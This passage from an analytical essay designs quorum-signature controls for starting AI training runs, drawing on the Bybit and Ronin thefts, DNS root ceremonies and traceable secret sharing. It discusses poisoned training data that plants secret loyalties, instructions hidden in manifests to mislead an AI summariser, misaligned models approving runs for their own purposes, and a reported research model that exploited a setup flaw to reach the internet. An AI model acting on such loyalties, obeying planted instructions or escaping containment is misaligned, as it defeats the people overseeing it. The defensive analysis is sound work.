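European payment law offers a model for the display. Under the European Commission's 2018 technical standards, a code that approves a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while approving, and a change to either makes the code invalid. If a customer approves €500 for their landlord, a thief can't use the code to send €5,000 or to pay someone else.

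The signature on a manifest already meets half of this rule, because it becomes invalid if anyone changes the file. The other half is that approvers must see what they are signing. At Bybit the signatures matched the harmful instruction perfectly, but the page showed a different one. To prevent this, each approver's device should

1. receive the exact bytes to be signed, rather than a page or picture made by the launcher's software;
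2. refuse the manifest if it contains unknown or repeated fields;
3. fetch the files listed in the manifest that it needs to display, and check their hashes;
4. show every field, and mark the stated purpose as the engineer's own words;
5. sign the same bytes that it has just displayed.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a display generated by trusted software raised AI reviewers' detection rate from 30% to 98%. Their experiments had no human participants.

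The display program also becomes a target, because anyone who can alter it can deceive every approver who uses it. The laboratory could install a fixed version on the approvers' devices and require the quorum of four to approve any change. The program should not be a web page that loads fresh code at each visit, which is how one altered page reached all of Bybit's signers.

The five approvers could also be divided among display programs from different teams, as they could be among identity providers, so that one corrupt program misleads at most two of them. The programs must not share a library for reading the manifest, or one altered library would affect all five approvers. Choudhury, whose company sells such tools, recommends that signers check requests in an interface other than their usual one.

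An easier check is for approvers to compare hashes by telephone before signing. The head of safety reads out the first 16 characters of the manifest's hash, and the head of security compares them with the hash on another device. This reveals whether someone has sent them different files. It doesn't help if both have received the same bad manifest, or if the device shows one hash and signs another. To guard against the second problem, the screen and the signing key should ideally be in the same dedicated device.

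### What an approver can judge

An approver may not understand what is in the manifest even if the display shows it accurately. A hash is useful only for comparison, such as checking that the starting checkpoint is the same as last month's. It doesn't show what the checkpoint does, so approvers who see only hashes are in effect trusting whoever chose the files.

Few approvers would keep reading every configuration in full. At ten seconds a line, an approver could read a 2,000-line configuration in about five and a half hours. For 36 large runs a year, that would be 200 hours of reading for each approver, before they looked at any code or data.

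Most runs resemble an earlier one, so the display should compare the manifest with the last one that the approvers signed. For the run to improve the newest model's mathematics, the start of the comparison might be

```
configuration     1,988 lines unchanged, 12 changed
code              3 files changed
container image   unchanged
data list         60 files added, 2 removed
checkpoint        changed: output of approved run lab-2027-001
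accelerator-hours 5,000,000 -> 7,200,000
```

The approver can then open the 12 changed lines and the three changed code files. A program can produce this comparison by simple rules, without judgement about which changes matter. That is important because one changed line can load a different data file or turn off a filter.

The approver's device must choose the earlier manifest itself. If the launcher chose it, a dishonest engineer could pick one that already contained the suspicious setting, and the display would show no change. Small changes can also add up. After ten runs that each alter 12 lines, the configuration may differ from the original in 120 places, although no approver saw more than 12 changes at once. The laboratory could guard against this by reading one configuration in full every few months and comparing later manifests with that one as well as with the previous manifest.

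**The training data** is the hardest part to judge, because nobody can read all of it. Suppose an approver reads 100 examples that their own device has picked at random. If a share *p* of the data is poisoned, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned example is

```
1 − (1 − p)^100
```

An approver who reads 100 random examples has a 63% chance of seeing a poisoned one if one in 100 is poisoned, but less than a 10% chance if one in 1,000 is. At one in 1,000, the approver would need to read about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and might still not recognise it. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to train, which would be one in 1,000 in a set of 60 million. Approvers can improve their odds by sampling mainly from the 60 added files, if they have already examined the older files properly.

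A reader can see what has changed in a manifest and judge whether it is complete and its purpose plausible, but can't tell from it whether a model will acquire a hidden loyalty. There is no known prototype, so nobody has measured how often approvers of training runs would catch a bad manifest.

### Dividing the review

The laboratory's five approvers have different expertise, so it makes sense for each to concentrate on the parts they understand:

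| Part of the manifest | Who reads it | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data list and samples | Heads of research and safety | Does the data suit the purpose, and does anything look planted? |
| Code, container image and configuration | Heads of research and security | Do the changes do what the engineer says? |
| Starting checkpoint | Heads of security and safety | Did an approved run produce it? |
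| Accelerators, hours and dates | Cluster manager and board member | Does the purpose need this much computing? |

Three people may each sign on the assumption that someone else has checked the data. If the head of security, the cluster manager and the board member approve a run, they meet the three-of-five rule even though neither person responsible for the data has looked at it. Only six of the ten possible groups of three include someone responsible for checking each part of the run.

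To close this gap, each reader could sign a separate statement that includes the manifest's hash and names the part they have read. The verifier would require a statement for every part as well as the three approvals. The statement doesn't prove that the reader was careful, but it makes one person answerable for each part.

Dividing the work also makes deception easier. If only the head of research has read the data, an attacker can plant poisoned data by misleading that one person, because the other two rely on that person's judgement. The effective quorum for the data is then one. Requiring both readers for every part would raise it to two, but in this arrangement the laboratory would need all five approvers for every run. A reasonable compromise is to require two readers for the data and the code, where a harmful change is easiest to hide, and one for the rest. Reading those two parts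 would require the heads of research, safety and security, so any one of them could hold up a run.

### Summaries written by AI

A language model can read a 2,000-line manifest in seconds and explain it in plain language, so approvers will be tempted to read its summary instead. But an approver who reads only the summary won't notice if the manifest differs from it, much as Bybit's signers didn't notice that the transaction they were signing differed from the one on the page.

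The summary can be wrong because the model made a mistake or because someone manipulated the model. The code comments, data and stated purpose all come from the launcher's side and could contain instructions to the model, like those planted in Chepuri and Srivastava's robot trials. The laboratory's newest model would be a particularly bad choice to write the summary, even though it is the obvious one. If it already had a secret loyalty, it would be describing a run that might strengthen or remove that loyalty. A model from another developer is safer, although sending it the manifest may reveal trade secrets.

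AI review is more useful when people can check its results. A model's finding that line 1,412 turns off a data filter is easier to check than a finding that "the changes are minor", because the approver can open that line. A model can also rate training data for signs of poisoning, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, and cover far more of it than a person could read.

The laboratory should place AI comments below the comparison the display program makes by fixed rules, and the comments should never hide any part of it. A model's objection could send a manifest back for closer reading, but its approval should not count as one of the three signatures. Otherwise, an attacker who had learned to fool the model would need signatures from only two people.

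### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The laboratory starts only a few dozen large runs a year, so its approvers have time to read each manifest. They would not have time if every small alteration to a run needed a quorum. The deliberate restarts that Wan and colleagues counted at ByteDance come to more than 100 a day. If each had needed three signatures, approvers there would have had to sign over 300 times a day, and a signature would have been weak evidence that anyone had read the request.

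A stricter rule can therefore weaken the quorum. Approvers can sign the planned stages of a long run and limits on the learning rate, which reduces the number of requests without letting engineers change whatever they like. The laboratory could also limit the number of open requests and group minor code changes into one weekly amendment.

Repeated requests are a risk even in small numbers, because an engineer whose manifest has been refused could change a few words and send it to the three approvers who seem least likely to object. The display should therefore show every approver any earlier refusals of similar manifests and the reasons for them.

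The laboratory can test its approvers with false manifests that contain a known fault, such as an unexplained data file. If an approver accepts one, the signing device would report the test instead of signing, so nobody could use the result to start a run. If the approvers miss half of these faults, adding more approvers is unlikely to help as much as a better display or fewer requests. Very short reading times would also be a warning, but a long reading time proves little because the approver may have left the screen open.

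### A waiting period with a right to cancel

The one-day delay that helps approvers catch forged logins also gives them time to find a mistake after they have signed. During the delay, all five should be able to see the complete manifest, and any one of them can cancel the run. SEAL's *Timelock Configuration*, guidance from a group of cryptocurrency security specialists, says the delay need not be long. It says the most important things are that the full action is visible after signing and that somebody has a final opportunity to review and cancel it.

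The delay has to start when the quorum is complete. CodeHawks' *Timelock starts at proposal time, not at quorum* (2025) describes a wallet that counted its seven-day delay from the proposal. An attacker could propose a payment, wait a week, collect three approvals at once and execute it immediately. The sample Securosys policy has a similar weakness because its 24 hours run from the request. If the engineer submits a manifest on Monday and the third approver signs on Thursday, the delay has already ended and nobody has time to object. The verifier's own delay prevents this because it runs from the third signature.

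Four Pillars proposes delaying changes to a platform's most important settings by at least 48 hours. A one-day delay is probably enough before the laboratory starts a training run, and a week is better before it changes the rules. If the whole cluster stood idle for the day before a run, the laboratory would lose 240,000 accelerator-hours, or about 3% of the planned run. The actual loss should be much smaller, because the approvers can sign while the previous job is still running. An urgent correction during a run is harder to delay. The laboratory could shorten the wait to one hour for a code change that doesn't alter the data or checkpoint, provided two people who understand the code have read it.

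The delay is useful only if someone checks the manifest again before it ends. The two approvers who did not sign are the best people to do this, preferably with a different display program from the one their colleagues used. At Bybit, a delay alone might have achieved nothing if everyone had kept looking at the altered page. At Drift, a second reader would have had no time to act. The verifier should send the notice directly to the approvers, because an attacker who controls the launcher's software could otherwise leave out the people most likely to object.

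The length of the delay must be part of the approval rule, so that changing it takes four signatures and a week's notice. The delay should carry over automatically when the laboratory replaces an approver. If a new rule shortens it, the display should show that change at the top, for example as "waiting period: 24 hours → none", because approvers who think they are only replacing a colleague may not look for it.

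## Stolen keys and colluding approvers

An attacker who can neither tamper with the verifier nor mislead the approvers about a manifest can still get three signatures by theft, coercion or collusion. These need different defences:

| | Does the approver know? | Does the approver want the run? | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | No | No | Keys in hardware, alarms for unexpected signatures, regular replacement of keys |
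| Coercion | Yes | No | A delay before the start, a silent alarm, protection from dismissal |
| Collusion | Yes | Yes | Approvers with different employers and interests, and records that outsiders check |

A security key makes theft much harder, for example, but does nothing against somebody who forces its owner to enter the PIN.

### The chance of losing three keys

Suppose each key has a chance *p* of falling into an attacker's hands within a year, and the thefts are independent, so losing one key doesn't make losing another more likely. The chance that the attacker gets at least *m* of *n* keys is

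```
P = sum, for k from m to n, of  C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
```

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* keys out of *n*. If *p* is 5%, the laboratory's three-of-five rule gives

```
10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²  +  5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95  +  0.05⁵  =  0.00116, or 0.12%
```

Now add a 1% chance of one event that exposes every key, such as a flaw in a model of security key that all five approvers use. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If its chance is *q*, the total becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × *P*:

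| Rule | Independent thefts only | With a 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.003% |

The 5% and 1% are illustrative because there is no data on theft rates for training approvals, but comparing the columns is still useful. If all thefts are independent, three-of-five is about 43 times safer than a single key. The shared event reduces this to about five times. With the shared event, requiring a fourth signature lowers the risk only from 1.11% to 1.003%. The laboratory would gain more by buying its security keys from several manufacturers.

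Undetected thefts also add up. If the approvers keep the same keys for five years, each key has a 23% chance of being stolen, and the chance that a thief ends up with three keys is 8%, even if the thefts are independent. If they replace every key each year, a thief has to start again, and the five-year risk falls to about 0.6%.

### The Ronin theft

In March 2022 thieves defeated a five-of-nine quorum by breaking into one company. Sky Mavis, the maker of the video game Axie Infinity, ran a blockchain called Ronin and a bridge that held users' money on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. The bridge paid out a withdrawal once five of its nine validators, computers with signing keys, had signed it. *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the theft, says that Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators, one too few to forge a withdrawal.

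The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, while Sky Mavis was struggling to serve its many users, the DAO gave it permission to sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The thieves tricked one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took over its four validators. They then used the old permission to get the DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server.

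The thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the loss at $600 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and Fortune (2022) reported that the theft was discovered six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw funds. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

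The rule required five signatures, but a thief who controlled Sky Mavis could get all five, so the effective quorum was one organisation. Without the forgotten permission, the effective quorum would still have been only two organisations, because a thief with Sky Mavis's four keys would have needed just one of the other five. If each of those five keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the thief would have had a 23% chance of getting at least one.

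Sky Mavis responded by adding validators. According to Ronin, there were 11 soon after the theft, with a target of 21 within three months and a long-term goal of more than 100. Adding validators helps only if separate organisations run them, because a thief who breaks into one company gets all of its keys. A second change, requiring a person to take part in very large withdrawals, would help even if the thief had enough keys to approve a withdrawal.

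The laboratory could make the DAO's mistake if an approver going on holiday let an assistant's computer sign for them. It should either forbid this or give each deputy a separate key that expires on a fixed date, and count the deputy's and approver's signatures together as one vote.

### Testing whether approvers are independent

The laboratory can look for similar weaknesses by listing what its approvers have in common and counting how many votes a single failure would expose. The table assumes that the approvers use three identity providers, as recommended for staff logins, but that nobody has yet separated anything else:

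| What approvers may share | At the laboratory | Votes exposed by one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Four are on the staff | 4 |
| Manager | The same four work for the chief executive | 4 |
| Device maker | All five use one model of security key | 5 |
| Identity provider | Two use A, two use B and one uses C | 2 |
| Location | Four keep their devices at the head office | 4 |
| Recovery path | One security team replaces all lost keys | 5 |

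A row passes if its number is below the quorum of three, so only the identity providers pass. To pass, a row needs at least *n* / (*m* − 1) separate groups, rounded up, with fewer than *m* approvers in each. The laboratory therefore needs three groups in every row, as it did for identity providers. It could meet this standard for devices within weeks, but for employers it would have to give at least three of the five votes to outsiders, which is a much larger change.

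A company that passes every row of the test should still assume that its effective quorum is two, not three, because two well-chosen failures could be enough to defeat it. If two approvers share a device maker and two others share a manager, an attacker who exploits both connections has four votes. To need three separate failures, all five approvers would have to differ in every respect, which is hardly practical.

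The table would also not have shown the permission that Ronin's thieves used, because the DAO was a separate organisation with its own validator. The laboratory should therefore also ask which other people or programs can trigger a signature from each key.

### Why the formula does not describe collusion

The designers of the key ceremony for the DNS root put the chance that conspirators could compromise the main key at less than one in 1,000,000 if 5% of participants are dishonest, according to a description of the ceremony quoted by the Internet Society (2015). If each participant's dishonesty were independent of the others', a chance that low would require a conspiracy of at least five particular people. The chance that four particular people are all dishonest would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, and for five it would be 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million.

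But conspirators don't turn dishonest separately and then happen to meet. One person decides to cheat and chooses the others, probably starting with friends, subordinates or people in debt. For three particular approvers, the chance is

```
P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)
```

If three approvers each have an independent 5% chance of turning dishonest, the chance that all three do is 0.0125%. If instead the first has a 5% chance of turning dishonest, the second has a 50% chance of going along with a trusted colleague, and the third has an 80% chance of going along with the other two, the chance is 2%, or 160 times as high. These numbers are invented, and no company could measure the real ones, because they depend on the relationships between the approvers and on what the run is worth to them.

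The DNS figure is therefore best used to compare divisions of roles, not to estimate how often conspiracies happen. The laboratory shouldn't tell its board that the chance of collusion is 0.12% a year.

### Approvers who answer to one person

The laboratory's chief executive has no vote but can dismiss four of the five approvers. Dismissing one leaves one fewer person who could sign, but the chief executive gains by choosing a successor and by frightening the remaining approvers.

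Changing the laboratory's trust list takes four signatures, and the chief executive employs four of the approvers. If all four give in to pressure, they can remove the board member from the list. Replacing one of these employees with a second outside approver would prevent this, because any two approvers can block a rule change. Alternatively, the laboratory could require the board member's signature on every rule change, but it would then need a plan for that person's absence.

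The chief executive could also replace the approvers gradually. If the heads of safety, research and security leave in successive years, three loyal successors make a quorum, and each replacement may look routine. The board should therefore choose approvers itself. It could also bar new approvers from voting for a few months, and let a dismissed approver continue to cancel suspicious runs, but not approve any, until the board has reviewed the dismissal.

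A shared financial interest can have a similar effect without any threats. Suppose all five approvers own shares in the laboratory, and a rival is about to release a better model. Each may sincerely believe that a hurried run is safe enough, and each would lose money by refusing. Their opinions are no longer independent, even though they haven't conspired. Paying outside approvers a fixed fee, with no shares and no bonus for finished runs, would remove part of this pressure.

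AI systems could further reduce the number of independent approvers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI system replaces senior staff. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits beyond obeying the law, but management argues that this would harm productivity, and the resulting system will follow unethical orders as long as they are legal.

If the laboratory gave approval keys to five AI models, whoever wrote their instructions would control all five votes. Using models from different developers wouldn't help if the same person instructed them all. A misaligned model might also approve runs for purposes of its own. Thiergart and colleagues classify misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific defences against them to later versions of their draft standard.

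The trust list should therefore contain only people. The verifier can't enforce this completely, because an approver could let an AI assistant decide and touch the security key whenever the assistant asks. Regular tests with faulty manifests might reveal the habit if the assistant misses faults a careful person would find.

### Does needing more conspirators help?

A quorum at least forces a dishonest executive to persuade three people instead of one, and it leaves evidence of who they were. Both safeguards help somewhat, but less against a chief executive than against an ordinary employee.

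Suppose each person the executive approaches has a chance *r* of reporting the plan. After *k* approaches, the chance that at least one person has reported it is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. If *r* is 20%, the risk of exposure rises from 20% with one approach to 49% with three, which might well deter somebody with a career to lose. If fear of dismissal reduces *r* to 2%, the risk with three approaches is only 6%. The quorum is therefore much more useful in a company where people can safely report wrongdoing.

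An executive also doesn't have to reveal the plan. They can describe the run as urgent and legitimate, and approach only the approvers who rarely ask questions. If three approvers conspire, either of the other two can still cancel the run during the one-day delay. The conspirators would need a manifest that looks harmless to both, or a day when neither is paying attention.

When approvers sign separately, their signatures are evidence of who approved the run. This evidence deters people who expect somebody to investigate and punish them. Conspirators who expect to seize power, as in Forethought's scenarios, may also expect to control the investigators. An approver can also claim to have been deceived, and a signature can't disprove this. At the laboratory, the signatures would identify the three approvers but not the chief executive who gave the order. Before they sign, approvers should therefore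 record any instructions or pressure in a log that the chief executive doesn't control.

### Selling and renting keys

An approver could also sell a vote to an outsider. In a secret ballot, the buyer normally can't tell whether the seller kept the bargain. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, describes how a protected hardware enclave can give the buyer that assurance. The voter creates the key inside an enclave that will sign a ballot only for the buyer's candidate, and the enclave proves this restriction to the buyer. The voter can still use the key freely for everything else.

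The wallet platform in *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) shows that we can't safely assume one person or organisation controls each private key. Renting out keys is therefore a practical possibility, at least for cryptocurrency wallets.

The buyer of a single training approval wouldn't need any of this technology, because the signature shows that the approver has delivered. An enclave would help with longer bargains, for instance by letting the buyer use an approver's vote for a year or by guaranteeing that the approver will never sign a rival's manifests. Kelkar and colleagues point out that the seller can switch off a single enclave, so the buyer can be sure only that nobody else will use the vote. A network of enclaves could make the buyer's access more reliable.

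Their remedy is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that somebody has unrestricted use of the key. An ordinary proof shows only that the key was used in a calculation, which could have happened inside the buyer's enclave. The stronger proof requires the key to be readable outside any such enclave. In one version, the voter uses an enclave program that gives them the key on demand, and the enclave certifies this. In the other, the voter must solve a puzzle within a time limit using a Bitcoin-mining chip. The chip accepts only unencrypted inputs, and the inputs needed to solve the puzzle reveal the key to whoever runs the chip. Kelkar and colleagues built working prototypes of both.

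The proof has two weaknesses for approving training runs. First, it shows that somebody has full use of the key, but not that this person is the approver. Second, an approver's key doesn't control their own money, so they could sell it outright and lose nothing except perhaps their job. Kelkar and colleagues consider the proof enough to deter bribery where the same key controls the voter's money, since few people would reveal that key for a bribe.

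The other weakness is that the key must at some point exist in readable form, whereas a security key is meant never to reveal the key it holds. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) offers a version that needs far fewer calculations and might run on standard hardware, but the prover must still know the key in readable form.

The laboratory should keep its keys in hardware and take steps at enrolment to prevent approvers from renting them out. If each approver creates a key in front of a colleague, on a device the laboratory has supplied, the key can't originate in a buyer's enclave. An approver can still lend somebody the device and the PIN. Requiring approvers to bring their devices to unannounced meetings would make a long rental riskier, but it wouldn't stop an approver who signs whatever the buyer sends.

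### Tracing leaked key shares

With threshold signatures, approvers could also sell their shares of the joint key. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises for shares online and promises sellers that they will be paid and won't be caught. A numbered share identifies its holder, but sellers could hide their shares inside a program that takes the missing shares as input and returns the key.

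In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem show how to identify the sellers by testing such a program without looking inside it. Each holder gets a point on the secret polynomial at a random position instead of at 1, 2 or 3, which doubles the size of a share. The program has to multiply any share an investigator enters by a Shamir weight that depends on the hidden positions.

The two-person example modulo 17 shows how this works. The secret line is 5 + 3*x*, and suppose one holder has the point at position 7, where the height is 9. The holder sells a program containing that point. An investigator enters two made-up shares, both at position 2, with heights 0 and 1:

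```
program(2, 0) = 10
program(2, 1) = 8
weight = 8 − 10 = −2 = 15        (modulo 17)

x / (x − 2) = 15   has the solution   x = 7
```

Only one holder has position 7, so the investigator has found the seller. With a higher threshold, the investigator repeats the test at several positions and solves for all the hidden ones. Boneh and colleagues extend the method to programs that sometimes give wrong answers and prevent the owner of the secret from framing an honest holder. They present tracing as a deterrent, since it can't stop anyone from leaking a share.

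Boneh and colleagues note that tracing is impossible once a full quorum colludes, because the members can rebuild the key and sell it instead of their shares. Tracing could therefore identify one or two approvers who sold their shares, but not three who worked together, which is the case that matters most to the laboratory.

Later work narrows the guarantee further. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the tracing in all earlier schemes, and it proposes stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for tracing a program that remembers earlier queries. A seller could keep a record of earlier queries by running an online service instead of handing over a program.

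There has been more progress on shared decryption keys. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, addresses the problem that a full quorum can sell a decryption key for a risk-free profit, and constructs systems that hold the sellers accountable. These systems might one day suit a laboratory that releases encrypted training data by quorum, but they don't cover signatures.

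With separate signatures, tracing a leaked key needs no special mathematics. An investigator who finds a signing key for sale computes the matching public key and looks up its owner in the trust list. This works even if all five approvers are selling their keys. The owner may say that somebody stole the key, and the investigator would need other evidence to tell whether that is true.

### Making coercion and collusion harder

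The DNS root shows one way to guard against coercion. An officer's smart card stays at the guarded site, and the officer keeps only the key to a deposit box there, so anyone who threatens an officer at home can't get a signature on the spot. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the protection comes from the building, the boxes and the other people present. The laboratory could keep its signing devices in guarded rooms in different cities, though this would slow approvals.

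A second PIN for emergencies would be cheaper. When an approver entered it, the device would sign as usual but silently alert the board member, who could cancel the run during the one-day delay. An attacker would then also have to stop the board member from cancelling the run. This works only if the attacker can't see the alert, so the alert should not pass through the company's systems.

An employer may press approvers to sign, so those who refuse need protection. An approver should be able to refuse without giving a reason, and for a year afterwards only the board should be able to dismiss them or cut their pay. Separate signatures make refusals harder to protect, because a chief executive who sees three names can work out which two approvers didn't sign. The laboratory could have an outside auditor collect the signatures and tell the staff only whether the quorum is complete. Investigators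 could still see who had signed.

Outside approvers don't depend on the laboratory for their careers. IANA requires all seven officers who can activate the root's HSMs to come from separate organisations unaffiliated with ICANN, its operating company or Verisign. At the laboratory, only one approver in five comes from outside, so three employees can still start a run. The laboratory could require at least one of the three signatures to come from an outside approver.

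Even IANA's officers are not wholly independent, because the operator's staff select them. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the officers must also be willing to serve without pay, although they can claim travel costs and a stipend. Those terms are reasonable for one or two ceremonies a year, but the laboratory would ask for far more work.

Vetting can exclude some people whom an outsider could easily bribe or threaten. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of access, each with deeper background checks and closer monitoring than the last. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Vetting does little about an honest person who later comes under pressure.

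Rotation limits how long a corrupt group can last. IANA can retire officers after five years, normally starting with the longest-serving, and replaces no more than one for this reason at each regular ceremony. IANA says it does this to minimise disruption and pass on knowledge, but a similar limit on replacements at the laboratory would also slow down an executive who wanted to fill its panel with allies. Frequent rotation adds risk, because every replacement is another chance to appoint the wrong person or, as at Drift, to slip in a false request.

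The laboratory could instead draw five approvers at random for each run from a pool of 15. If three people in the pool are corrupt, the chance that the draw includes all three is

```
C(12, 2) / C(15, 5) = 66 / 3,003 = 2.2%
```

If the panel is drawn at random, a briber wouldn't know in advance whom to pay. But if the conspirators can keep submitting manifests, 36 draws give them a 55% chance of getting all three onto the panel at least once. A refused manifest should therefore return to the same panel, even if its author has changed a few words, and the draw should use a random number published after the manifest arrives. Random selection also doesn't help if one person already controls most of the pool. If 12 of the 15 obey the chief executive, there is a 97.8% chance that at least three of them are on the panel.

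Revocation limits the damage from theft. When an approver reports a lost device, the verifier should reject the old key at once, cancel every unused approval that contains its signature, and list the past runs approved with that key so that somebody can check them. Some losses go unnoticed for months. IANA makes the holders of its recovery shares prove once a year that they still have them. The laboratory's approvers could prove that they still have their keys more often, by signing a fresh random number with each one, including the spares.

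A later audit is the main defence against a quorum that has already colluded. The laboratory starts so few large runs that an outside auditor could examine every one, interview the approvers separately and compare the stated purpose with the data and the finished model. The auditor needs the data because Lamerton and Roger found that questioning a model may not reveal a secret loyalty. The laboratory should therefore keep the exact files used in every approved run for several years, and store a copy of the manifests and signatures outside the company, where the chief executive can't have them deleted.

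## Who should hold the votes, and what happens when they do not answer

Approvers who don't depend on the company are harder for one person to control, but they usually know less about its training runs and take longer to reply. The laboratory could give votes to its staff alone, or to staff together with board members or outside auditors. For the largest runs, several governments could hold votes too. No company or government is known to have tried any of these panels on training runs, so the table rests on judgement:

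| Approvers | Secrecy | Competence | Time to answer | Who might capture them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Nothing leaves the company | High | Hours | The chief executive |
| Staff and board members | Little risk | Often low among directors | Days | The chief executive's allies on the board |
| Staff and outside auditors | Auditors see trade secrets | High if they specialise | Days | The company, if it hires and pays them |
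| Several governments | Rival states may learn about the run | Uneven | Weeks or months | Each state's own political interests |

Staff understand the code and data best. Giving them votes protects well against a rogue engineer or a thief with a stolen password, but does little to stop a chief executive who can dismiss them.

Board members have authority over the chief executive, so they are useful signers even if few of them can judge a configuration file. They can ask whether the purpose justifies the cost and whether anybody has pressured the staff to sign. A director who always follows the head of research's advice does not provide an independent check.

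Outside auditors could bring independence and expertise. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a company might have to submit a structured argument that a planned run is acceptably safe, and independent assessors could comment on it. Companies already plan and assess their largest runs at length, so Belfield expects sharing the assessment to add little work.

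Companies are more likely to object to the loss of secrecy. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing its trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which an outsider reads the records in a controlled room and takes away only what they can remember. The laboratory's auditor could read manifests and data on the premises in the same way. The board should hire the auditor for a fixed term that the chief executive cannot cut short, to make the auditor harder to capture.

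For most runs, the laboratory would probably do best to give votes to three staff members, one board member and one auditor, and to require that at least one of the three required signatures come from outside the staff. The cluster manager is the obvious person to give up a vote, because the manager's team also runs the verifier. The manager could still check the machines and dates in each manifest.

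### What companies do now

AI companies already require several people to approve some sensitive actions, but none of the documents described here sets out a quorum of signatures needed to start a training run.

The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes fairly close to requiring several signatures for a training run. It calls for two people to approve critical operations on "covered models", a rule known as dual authorisation. Covered models are advanced models that pass capability thresholds set by the company. Companies would train them in isolated parts of the network that run only tested and signed code. A company could enforce dual authorisation cryptographically by requiring two people to sign the code for each run. Their signatures would not cover the data, the starting checkpoint or the limits unless they also signed a manifest. The standard is meant to make such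 security possible by 2028 or 2029 and does not describe current practice.

*OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* (McKay, June 2024) reported that OpenAI required approval from several people for infrastructure changes and for access to unreleased model weights. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased weights. These rules make weights harder to steal and systems harder to alter, but they don't necessarily stop a researcher who already has access from starting a run.

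OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The reasons were a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

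The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a later pause, in which OpenAI halted training of its strongest models after a research model exploited a setup mistake in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had resumed frontier training by late October, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger containment the company had built.

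These pauses show that a company can delay valuable runs when its leaders want to. A quorum matters when the leaders want to go ahead and other people think they shouldn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but it doesn't describe a signature those people must give.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that much of the compute freed by a refusal would go to other models. In the week after new restrictions on Astra took effect on 7 August, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If the laboratory's approvers refuse a run, its engineers will likewise look for other uses for the 10,000 accelerators. The approvers should ask what those uses will be, and the cap on unapproved jobs matters more after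 a refusal.

### Votes for governments

Belfield proposes a gradual route to government approval. Companies would first notify their government of the largest planned runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need advance permission, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Only a few companies carry out runs of this size, and Belfield expects each to do one or two a year. Governments could therefore vote on the laboratory's one or two largest runs and leave the other few dozen to its own panel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows for a similar division, with different stakeholders approving different types of update to AI chips.

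Belfield goes further and proposes an international "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Advanced chips could have a built-in lock and would begin a training run only after all parties had approved it cryptographically. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto, much like the shared start switch that Sastry and colleagues propose. The lock would also make smuggled chips less useful, since they wouldn't work without the approvals.

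*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls such a permission an operating licence. A chip would refuse certain work, such as a very large training run, unless it held a valid licence signed by the right authorities. With three governments, the possible rules are:

| Signatures required | Governments needed to permit a run | Governments needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 3 |
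| A majority | 2 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 1 |

The first rule protects companies against an unfair shutdown, because all three governments would have to withhold their signatures to stop a run. It does little to prevent a dangerous run, since a government that wants its own company to go ahead can sign. The last rule prevents a government from approving a run alone, but it lets any government stop everybody's training. A majority rule lets two governments stop the third.

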